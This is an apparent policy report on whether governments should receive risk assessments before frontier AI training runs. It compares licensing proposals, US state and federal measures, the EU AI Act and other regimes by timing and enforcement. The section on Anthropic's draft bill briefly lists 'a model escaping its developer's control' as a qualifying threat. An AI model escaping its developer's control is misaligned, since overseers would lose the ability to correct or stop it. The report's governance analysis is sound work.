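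The Nimrod's engineers could inspect the plane and correct a bad assumption, but a company that hasn't started training has no model to inspect, so someone else should probably look for flaws in its argument before officials rely on it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that independent assessors could comment on the company's case, or that outside auditors could carry out the assessment themselves. Such auditors would have less reason than the company to favour starting the training run, but they would know much less about the model.

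### Belfield's gradual path

Belfield proposes introducing the three powers in stages. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier runs. As models became more capable and the risks rose, regulators would require a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case. Eventually regulators might have to approve each run in advance, as they already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. If they weren't satisfied that the risks were low enough, the run would not take place.

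To give companies a reason to cooperate, Belfield also suggests that governments make access to large numbers of advanced chips conditional on taking part. Authorities would halt a run that a company had failed to report, and could penalise both the company and the data centre. Even a requirement only to notify would have some force, because a company can't train a frontier model without chips.

Starting with notification gives officials time to learn which companies' forecasts to trust, by comparing several filings with the finished models. They would then be much less likely to refuse a safe run or approve a dangerous one. Belfield would have governments move from one stage to the next as risk rises, but gives no event or measurement that would trigger the move, so a government could stay at notification for years because nobody had decided that the risk had risen enough.

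The scheme also assumes that frontier training will keep needing enormous amounts of computation in a few conspicuous places. Belfield accepts that the case for the scheme would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the computation needed or developers could spread training across many sites.

### Salvador's certification board

Salvador's scheme in *Certified Safe* goes straight to approval. The steps up to and during training would be as follows:

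1. While still planning, the company talks informally with the agency about which features and abilities would be hard to show to be safe. It then reports how much compute it intends to use.
2. If the run is large enough, the agency sets up a certification board of independent machine learning experts, senior inspectors and any consultants the board wants. The board decides how closely to examine the project, looking at the company's experience, any unusual design features and how soon it hopes to release the model.
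3. The company submits its application. The board concentrates on the forecasts and on whether the safety and security measures are really in place, and can demand whatever information it needs.
4. If the board is satisfied, the agency issues a Training Authorization, which fixes the amount of compute, the timetable and the data centres. The company tells the agency when it starts.
5. Inspectors visit during training. If test scores fall outside the forecast range, the company has to revise its forecasts, and if the new ones are much higher, it has to tighten security.

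The consent is therefore conditional. The board could force a pause if, for example, a model matched the best in the world a third of the way through training and was still expected to improve a lot. It could also pause a run if it would probably have refused permission based on the revised forecast. In the mock filing, the company predicts a score of 35–50% after 25 trillion tokens. If the model scored 60% at that point, the company would have to produce a new forecast, and the board would have to consider whether it would have authorised the run based on that forecast.

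This partly answers the complaint that nobody can forecast a new model well enough to approve it, because the board's approval would depend on the forecast continuing to hold during the run. Salvador also tries to limit the delay by having the company and the agency draw up the requirements and tests for a second, pre-release approval while the model trains, so that most of this work would not lengthen the timetable.

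In 2024, Salvador accepted that the first version of such a law might require approval only before release, with approval before training added once models became more tempting to thieves. Anthropic's recent postponement of a training run suggests that at least one company now thinks theft is a serious enough problem to justify waiting.

### Amodei's power to block

In November 2026, Amodei published principles for legislation that cover risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving AI, and the pace of progress across the industry. The principle on testing includes the power to block training. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, officials could use this power against "an unacceptable risk to the public", but only through "a well-defined administrative process", to prevent arbitrary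 or secret decisions.

The principle on pace has a similar implication. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that in September Amodei considered two methods, capping the compute that companies spend on capability research and blocking models that reach capability thresholds without matching safety and security. Amodei now prefers the second because it rewards companies for making models safer. Parekh thinks the principles on testing and pace together come close to a "license to train".

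Amodei's proposal is close to licensing, but a company must have a licence before it starts the licensed activity, and nothing in Amodei's wording would make a company wait for one. If the government said nothing, the run could begin, and officials who wanted to stop it would have to show that the risk was unacceptable. The proposal is therefore a review with a power to block. The difference matters a great deal when a filing has a vague security section, because the company could start training without clarifying it unless the government intervened.

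The principles would require companies to assess each run and to share key sensitive information with independent evaluators, regulators or both. They don't clearly require companies to send the assessment to the government, or to send it before training starts. A power to block training is of little use if officials first learn of a run when it is half finished, so a law based on the principles would need to set a filing date.

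On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay that also calls for limits on how capable AI becomes. Parekh points out that they named no government role or means of enforcement, so their proposal involves none of the three powers.

Neither of the waiting periods Amodei describes would give officials time to read an assessment before training. He proposes legislation that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen that wait considerably. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait as an experiment. It applies to each model that "advances the frontier", according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

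Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, assuming it began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement. The 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if a company kept to it throughout. Both estimates are very uncertain, but they are much larger than the two or three days estimated for the six-week delay in pre-training.

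Amodei later defended his preference for a formal process in a post translated in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He argues that an agency with blanket authority to block models may never develop a rigorous procedure and may end up approving too much. In his view, an agency is often stricter in practice when it has to defend its decisions, for instance in court.

He gives no examples, and the argument is convenient for a company that would be subject to the rules, but it is still plausible. However, it only supports making officials give reasons, and a legislature could also require an approval agency to explain both its approvals and its refusals. It doesn't show that the government should have the burden of proof.

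### The standard for refusing a run

Officials who can stop a run need a test for when to do it. The most specific recent attempt to write one is a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers in October 2026, though it concerned finished models. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes the procedure. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine a company and its models, and the company could pay them as long as they stayed independent. If they found a sufficiently grave risk, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. No other part of the government could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use.

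Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reports that a court could halt a model for 45 days and that the draft included a $500 million revenue test. To qualify, a threat had to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

The wording around the figures matters more than the figures themselves. TechSpot describes models that "could cause" this much harm. Almost any frontier model that is good at hacking could, so on that reading the government would have grounds to block most of them. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* (2026) reports a much narrower test, in which the threat has to be imminent. If a legislature copied this test into a pre-training law, officials could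 never use it to block a run, because theft and misuse would still be weeks or months away.

The draft was unpopular with people who want strict rules. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, and could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic soon promised changes. In the post that 凤凰网 published, Amodei admits that the company shouldn't have packaged the text to look like a complete bill, and says he hadn't read it himself. His November principles cover training and drop the word "imminent", but they replace it with "unacceptable", which is very vague.

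**Probability.** A standard also needs to specify how likely the harm has to be. Take the invented range from the discussion of forecasting, in which experts put the chance of someone stealing the weights between 0.1% and 5%. Suppose that a thief would then have a 2% chance of causing harm above Anthropic's line. The chance of such harm from the run would be

0.001 × 0.02 = 1 in 50,000 at the low end, and

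0.05 × 0.02 = 1 in 1,000 at the high end.

Suppose the law sets the limit at 1 in 5,000. Some of the experts think the run's risk is well above that and others think it is well below, so neither the company nor the government can prove which side of the limit it is on. Whichever of them has to prove its case will lose. When experts disagree this much, the choice between requiring approval and giving the government a power to block may decide more cases than the limit itself.

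Some other fields set numerical limits on risk. US rules for rocket launches cap expected public casualties at 0.0001 per launch. A 1-in-50,000 chance of 50 casualties comes to 0.001, ten times that limit, so the example run would fail even on the optimistic estimate. Too many of these figures are invented to justify rejecting a real run. Launch engineers can also calculate where debris would fall and learn from a long record of failures, whereas nobody can estimate the theft and misuse of an unbuilt model with anything like that confidence.

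Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, compare broad standards, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with specific requirements. Specific rules are easier to enforce and make it clearer to companies what they must do, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The researchers recommend starting mostly with broad principles under close supervision, building up the regulator's expertise quickly, and adding more rules over time. One of their reasons is that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed instructions.

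AI rules are far less detailed than aviation rules. *Certified Safe* quotes a US rule under which a two-engine plane, from 400 feet above the runway, must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2%. An inspector can test that in an afternoon. No equivalent number limits how persuasive or deceptive a model may be.

Security is probably the best place to start with firm rules. A law could require the data centre to hold a certificate that it can withstand a given class of attacker. A filing with only one vague sentence on security would then fail without any debate about probabilities. Capability forecasts will need judgement for much longer. Given the state of risk assessment, Lifland expects disputes over judgement calls under any procedure.

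### Drugs, mergers and nuclear plants

Governments already decide whether private companies may begin risky or harmful projects, and they use very different clocks. These are three US examples.

| Project | Time limit | If the regulator says nothing | To stop the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of a new drug in people | 30 days | The trial may start | The regulator orders a hold and gives its reasons |
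| Large merger | 30 days, or longer if officials demand more information | The companies may merge | The government has to persuade a court |
| Nuclear power plant | 18 months, under a presidential order of 2025 | Construction can't start | The regulator withholds the permit |

**Drugs.** Under drug law, a regulator's silence has at different times meant that a company could sell its drug and that it had to wait. Both rules followed disasters. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine that it had tested for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. *Certified Safe* recounts that the medicine contained a chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A 1938 law then required companies to submit evidence of safety, but let them sell a drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't refuse it within 60 days.

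Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept thalidomide off the US market under that rule by repeatedly telling the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. The drug caused severe birth defects, mostly in other countries, and in 1962 Congress extended the limit to 180 days and required the FDA's explicit approval before a drug could be sold. To start a trial, a company still only has to file and wait 30 days.

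The 30-day rule is the natural one to copy, because starting to train a model is more like starting a drug trial than selling a drug, and because a slow office can't hold up training indefinitely under it. But by the time a drug reaches its first volunteers, the company has already made it and tested it on animals, and if it is dangerous, the harm falls mainly on the people in the trial. Before pre-training there is no model to test, and a stolen model could hurt people with no connection to the company. A 30-day wait is also longer relative to the work it delays. A phase of drug trials can last from a few months to four years, whereas pre-training in the mock filing takes 43 days, so the wait would be bearable only if the company filed while it was still preparing.

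Companies that plan a large merger notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days. Most deals go through. If officials are worried, they can demand many more documents, and the companies must then wait until 30 days after they supply them. This approach would suit AI filings well because it lets officials focus their limited attention on the filings that worry them. They could let a routine training run proceed and send detailed questions when a filing's security section is vague.

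To stop a merger, however, the government has to go to court, much as it would under Anthropic's draft bill. Judges in merger cases have a century of precedent, years of sales figures from both companies, and testimony from economists who broadly agree on how to measure a market. A judge deciding whether a planned model was too dangerous would hear from two sets of experts whose estimates differed by a factor of 50. Mistakes are also easier to correct in merger law, because a court can break up a company years later but can't undo the theft of a model's weights.

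**Nuclear plants.** Under the traditional US procedure, a company needs one permission to build a nuclear plant and another to operate it. The application for a construction permit is the closest existing equivalent to a pre-training safety case, since the company has to argue that a plant will be safe before any of it exists. The company needs explicit approval and can't proceed just because the regulator hasn't responded. Reviews have often taken years, and in 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months. If an AI company had to wait 18 months for approval, its proposed model would be obsolete.

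The science is different as well. Engineers can calculate how a reactor core will heat up if a pump fails, and can check the answer against decades of experience with similar plants. A plant under construction has no fuel in its core, so it can't melt down, and the commission can correct a mistake in the construction permit before it grants the operating licence. An AI model, by contrast, becomes more capable and more worth stealing while the company is still building it.

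## What laws and voluntary commitments require before training

No law or commitment covered here requires a company to give a government a risk assessment of a specific planned model before training starts. The European Union requires a notice that can fall due before training, but it is mainly about compute. South Korea and China require companies to hand over risk assessments, but only later. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies promised to assess risks before training and to share details with their governments, but both promises applied only "as appropriate". For about a year, the United States required companies to report planned training runs, until President Trump ended the requirement.

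To see where the gaps are, suppose that the company in the mock filing is American, has annual revenue of more than $500 million, sells its models in Europe and South Korea, and plans to start pre-training on 1 March 2027.

### The American reporting duty of 2024

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. The order gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" dual-use foundation models (Federal Register, 2023). These were broadly capable models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. The companies had to report any training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who held the model weights, how they guarded the weights, and how finished models performed in red-team tests.

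Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second also had to report the clusters, with their location and total computing power. The cluster in the mock filing can perform 2 × 10^20 operations a second, so the company would have had to report it as well as the training run.

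This was a notification duty in the sense used earlier, since nobody had to wait for a reply. It covered much of the plan and the security measures that belong in a pre-training assessment, but it didn't require a forecast of the model's capabilities or an argument that the run was safe enough to start.

Companies really did have to file. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as building or planning such models. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule to replace the one-off survey, which would have worked like this:

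1. Every quarter, a company emails the bureau if it is conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or plans one in the next six months.
2. The bureau sends questions, and the company has 30 days to answer them.
3. If an answer is incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct it. If officials want something clarified, it has seven.
4. A company with nothing new to report has to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it can stop filing.

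The questions had to cover the subjects in Biden's order, plus "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models and any risks to national security. That last topic was broad enough for officials to demand a capability forecast, or even a complete risk assessment. The rule wouldn't have required officials to ask for these, but it would have given them a standing right to do so before training began, which no other federal measure described here has done.

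The timetable meant that a training run could finish before officials heard of it. Notices were due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. If the company had been planning its March run since the summer, it would have had to report the run by 15 October, 137 days ahead, which leaves plenty of time for questions. But if it decided on the run on 20 January, the next notice would not be due until 15 April. Pre-training in the mock filing takes 43 days and would end on 13 April, two days before that notice was due.

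The bureau estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents combined, and thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one person, which is far less than a proper risk assessment would take.

The rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in mid-November 2024. Two months later, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, Trump revoked the order that the rule was meant to implement. Biden had relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence, so neither president needed Congress to create or end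 the duty. A later president could try the same route as long as Congress keeps the act in force.

### California's vetoed bill

In 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, whose first duties applied "before beginning to initially train" a covered model. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before starting, a developer would have had to:

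- protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers;
- be able to shut down promptly the training and every copy of the model that it controlled;
- write a safety and security protocol, and put a senior person in charge of following it;
- publish the protocol and send it to the state's Attorney General, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety.

The Attorney General could ask for the full version. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company was complying, and it had to describe how the company would test the model, what safeguards it would use and when it would shut everything down.

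A government would have received this demanding document, but it isn't a pre-training risk assessment as defined here, because it didn't have to predict what the planned model would be able to do or argue that this particular run was safe enough. A company could have used one protocol for several models, as companies do with their safety frameworks. The bill did require companies to assess whether a model could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, but only before they released the model or used it for something other than training and evaluation. The company's signed account of the risks could have reached the Attorney General as late as 30 days after that first use.

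SB 1047's security requirements were stricter than any now in force in the United States. The company with the one-sentence security section would have broken the law if it had started training with protections as minimal as those it described. If the violation led to harm, theft or an imminent threat to the public, the fine could have reached 10% of the market price of the training compute, or 30% for later violations. At the hypothetical prices used earlier, pre-training costs $208 million, so the maximum fine would be about $21 million for a first violation and $62 million for each later one. The state could also have asked a court for an injunction.

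Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and then convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. The bill that followed, SB 53, is based on their recommendations. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach very light-touch.

### The state laws that replaced it

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with heavier duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The act covers a developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past the compute threshold. The example company would therefore be covered from 1 March at the latest, but starting the run does not itself trigger any submission to California.

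The company must produce three kinds of document. The first is a published safety framework that covers all its frontier models. The framework has to explain how the company reviews risks when it decides to deploy a model or use one extensively inside the company, but it doesn't have to cover the decision to train one. The second is a transparency report on each new model, which the company has to publish by the time it deploys the model.

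The third report goes only to the state. According to the California Legislature's digest of the act, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" resulting from internal use of their models. Summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer can propose another reasonable schedule. This is the earliest of California's reports, and the word "any" may be broad enough to cover an assessment written before training. In the mock filing, staff will start using the new model for AI research two weeks after post-training, so a risk assessment written in February could well deal with internal use, and the company might then have to summarise it for the state.

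But California doesn't require the company to write that assessment in February. If it does write one, a summary sent at the end of March would arrive 30 days into a 43-day run. Officials would also see only the summary, which may leave out the details about access to the weights that they would want to question.

Legislators weakened this part of the bill before passing it. According to a later analysis for the California Legislature, one amendment removed the internal-use assessments from the public disclosures and made the summaries confidential. Another cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is about 0.5% of the example company's pre-training cost.

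The findings in SB 53 suggest that legislators meant to let developers decide whether to train. Legislators write that they want more transparency, but that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the aim as producing evidence for future laws. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims. The report calls SB 53 a critical first step but says it should not be the last word on how the country governs advanced AI.

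New York and Illinois have followed California. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, applies from 1 January 2027, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). Legislators have since rewritten it to resemble SB 53. The Illinois law is also very similar to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Thompson Coburn's *Illinois’s New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that it uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The law puts most of its duties on developers with revenue above $500 million and requires public transparency reports for new frontier models, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

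The Illinois law's whistleblower protections and its duty to make disclosures to the state begin on 1 January 2027, but companies have until 1 January 2028 to comply with its rules on frameworks and audits. On 1 March 2027, the example company would therefore be subject to laws in three states but would not have to give any of them a risk assessment of the run it was starting.

The Illinois audits could still matter for pre-training assessments. Each year, an outside auditor will check whether a large developer has followed its own published framework, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). If the framework promises a written assessment before every large run, the auditor can ask to see the assessments, and a missing one would be a breach. A company could therefore make a voluntary practice close to a legal duty by writing it into its framework,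 but it could also remove the promise if keeping it became inconvenient. New York's act originally required audits too, but legislators dropped the requirement after months of negotiation in which the industry had a lot of influence.

### The June 2026 order and its unpublished framework

The federal government returned to the subject in 2026, focusing on finished models. In an executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An unsigned draft had set the access period at 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

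The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is covered based on its ability to carry out cyberattacks, as measured by a classified set of tests. Under the framework, developers could also ask the government whether a model "under development" qualifies, which seems to allow asking before training. The agency can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so before training it could only extrapolate from the model's predecessor.

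The framework is secret, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* on 6 August, a few days after the agencies' deadline. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the administration to publish it. The advocacy group and its allies argued that Congress needs to see the framework to write guardrails into law, and that the public must be able to oversee a system for reviewing frontier models.

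The framework might invite companies to share their training plans, but it can't oblige them to, because the order makes participation voluntary. The order also states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing new models. A future duty to notify the government wouldn't necessarily be any of those, but it would need another legal basis.

### The European Union

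The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring companies to tell a government about a training run in advance. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training uses more than 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 requires the company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of the company learning that it will.

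The second is the important one, because companies plan their compute before they start training. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission explains that a company should estimate the total training compute before a large pre-training run and notify the Commission if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The estimate should be accurate to within about 30%. A company can calculate it from the chips it will use and the dates of the run, or from the model's parameters and training tokens. Officials could use the same two methods to check the mock filing.

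Including post-training, the example company's plan comes to 36 times the European threshold. If the company settles the plan on 1 February, its notice is due on 15 February, two weeks before training starts. If it settles the plan on 25 February, the notice is due on 11 March, ten days into the run. Because the deadline depends on when the company knows the size of the model, the notice will often arrive before training but doesn't have to.

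The notice must give the Commission what it needs to see that the model meets the condition, which in practice means the compute estimate. The company may also argue, possibly before training, that the model should be left out of the stricter category because, exceptionally, it poses no systemic risk despite its size. A company that accepts the category doesn't have to explain why its training run is safe enough to begin.

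Once a model is in that category, Article 55 requires the company to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to protect the model and the machines it runs on. Under the guidelines, a model's life starts with the large pre-training run. On that reading, the company has to manage these risks from the first day of the run, but it doesn't have to send anyone its assessment then. The guidelines also count later development by the same company as part of the model's life, so a very large new round of reinforcement learning on last year's model wouldn't need a new notice.

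Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that companies can follow to show they comply with the act. A signatory must have its safety framework ready within four weeks of notifying the Commission. It must send the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five working days of adopting it. It also writes a Model Report for each model and normally sends it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market.

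Unlike the notice, the Model Report has to include a safety argument. The company must justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable, describe its safety margins and list the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The Commission therefore receives a compute estimate near the start and a safety argument near the end, several months later. Requiring a draft Model Report with the notice, with forecasts in place of test results, would produce something very close to a pre-training risk assessment.

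Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the act and show its compliance in some other way.

The EU AI Act's duties for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. These powers give companies much more reason to take a European deadline seriously than a Californian one.

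Article 2 of the act excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. A company training a model solely for its own staff, as Anthropic did with Model 2, might therefore argue that it never has to notify the Commission. However, one of the act's recitals, the explanatory passages at the front, states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. But neither the recitals nor the Commission's guidelines are binding on their own. Until a court decides, the rule is weakest for internal models, which outsiders also know least about.

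### South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. If a system's training used more than 10^26 FLOP, a threshold set by decree, the company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and submit the results to the science minister. This is closer in substance to the proposal than the European notice is, because the minister receives findings about risk. But the duty applies only once training has passed the threshold, which the example run would do after about two weeks, roughly a third of the way through. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

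China requires a security assessment much later in the process. Under 2023 rules, a company must complete one and register its algorithm with the authorities if it offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. In practice, it does both before launch. The assessment covers training data, among other things, but focuses largely on whether the service will produce content that the state forbids. The rules have no compute threshold, so they cover many models far smaller than the one in the example run and may not cover a very large model used only inside the company.

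In 2023, the UK asked companies to justify a training run to the authorities before starting it, but it hasn't made this a legal duty. It has relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily with its AI Security Institute, which tests models.

### What companies have promised

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are the only text covered here in which companies promise both to assess risks before training and to share information with government. In Commitment I, they agree to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. In Commitment VII, they agree to tell the public how they are keeping their promises and to share more detailed information with trusted bodies, including their home governments, again "as appropriate".

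A company that fully followed both promises would write an assessment before a large run and show its government the parts that it couldn't publish. But both promises are qualified, and a company that used both qualifications could skip both steps without anyone being able to prove that it had broken its commitments. The commitments also don't set a deadline or say which office should receive the information.

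In a third promise, the companies agree that, in the extreme case, they won't develop a model at all if they can't keep its risks below their own thresholds. A company can hardly keep that promise without considering the risks before development starts, but it could consider them privately.

Some companies have also said in their own frameworks that they would tell governments about dangerous models. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic promised to notify a relevant part of the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the company's standard ones at the time. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that it aimed to share information with the authorities if a model reached one of its critical capability levels and posed a serious risk that the company hadn't dealt with. Both statements depend on what the company finds in a model, so they would normally apply only after it has something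 to test.

The same is true of the testing agreements with CAISI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the May 2026 agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had prioritized rapid innovation. They build on Biden-era arrangements that officials renegotiated, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). Staff who regularly test a company's models will probably hear something about the next one in conversation, but that is very different from receiving a written forecast.

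The newest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. Staff monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
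2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The first layer applies during training, earlier than most American rules do, but monitoring starts with the run, and none of the four layers involves a forecast beforehand. The reports go to the company's own board, not to the government. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The text leaves open turning the measures into law later. If a legislature enacted them unchanged, the law would require audits but leave the decision to start a run entirely to the company.

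### Proposals that could change this

Most pending American proposals follow the approach of the state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring companies to adopt and publish safety frameworks, and mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the three state laws. It also notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. More laws of this kind would impose the same duties in more places, but no company would have to meet them before training.

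In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a different kind of disclosure, in which companies would have to tell the government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). For the example company, this could include how much of the new model's design came from its predecessor and what the new model will do once staff start using it for research. The mock filing covers the second point in one sentence, so officials might learn more about it from this disclosure. However, the disclosure would not replace a capability forecast or a security plan.

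A new Congress meets in January 2027. If it enacted Amodei's November principles and made clear that companies must send each risk assessment to the government before training, that could be the first law to require this. Trump, who has resisted calls for new AI safety rules, would have to sign the bill, or Congress would have to override his veto.

### The rules side by side

| Instrument | Trigger | When the duty falls | What the company hands over, and to whom | Status in December 2026 |
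|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Plans to train above 10^26 operations | Before training, then continuing | Plans, security and test results, to the Commerce Department | Revoked January 2025 |
| Proposed US reporting rule | Run above 10^26 operations, under way or planned within six months | Each quarter; answers within 30 days | Notice and answers to questions, to the Commerce Department | Never took effect |
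| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | Before initial training | Redacted safety protocol, to the Attorney General | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; most duties need $500 million in revenue | Every three months by default; also at deployment | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments, to the Office of Emergency Services; other reports are public | In force |
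| New York RAISE Act | Frontier models, much as in SB 53 | Mainly at deployment | Public framework and reports; incident reports to the state | Applies from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations; most duties need $500 million in revenue | Mainly at deployment; yearly audits | Disclosures to the state; public framework and reports | Begins January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
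| US order of June 2026 | Result of a classified cyber test | Up to 30 days before release to partners | Access to the model, for federal agencies | Voluntary; framework unpublished |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Within two weeks of knowing | Compute estimate, to the Commission | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Signing it, for models with systemic risk | Framework soon after the notice; Model Report by market launch | Both documents, to the AI Office | Voluntary; in use |
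| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP | Once training has used that much | Results of risk management, to the science minister | In force; fines delayed |
| China's 2023 rules | Public service that could influence opinion | Before launch, in practice | Security assessment and registration, to the authorities | In force |
| Seoul commitments | Signing them | Before and during training, "as appropriate" | Details that can't be public, to the home government, "as appropriate" | Voluntary |
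| CAISI agreements | Signing one | Before release | Access to the model, for CAISI | Voluntary |
| White House accord | Signing it | During training and deployment | Nothing to the government | Voluntary |

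## When companies would file, who would read it and how it would be checked

A law requiring companies to file pre-training assessments would first have to define which runs it covers. Most laws and drafts so far use training compute, because a company can calculate it in advance, but compute has become a poor guide to how capable a model will be.

### Which runs would need a filing

The clearest evidence of this comes from Anthropic, whose chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote in December 2026 that people tend to overestimate the compute behind its models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each, often far less, and some advanced the state of the art. A filing rule that applied only to runs above 10^26 FLOP would have missed most of that year's Claude models.

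A huge run can also produce an unremarkable model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but Grok 4 wasn't much better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

Compute fails as a trigger partly because better training software, as Epoch AI explains, lets a company reach the same capability with less of it. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a company could match the example run after two years with 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the American threshold. Legislators could keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would bring in smaller companies.

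Distillation gives a small model some of a large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. Officials should already have a filing for the large model if the same company built it, but they may have nothing if the company distilled a competitor's model.

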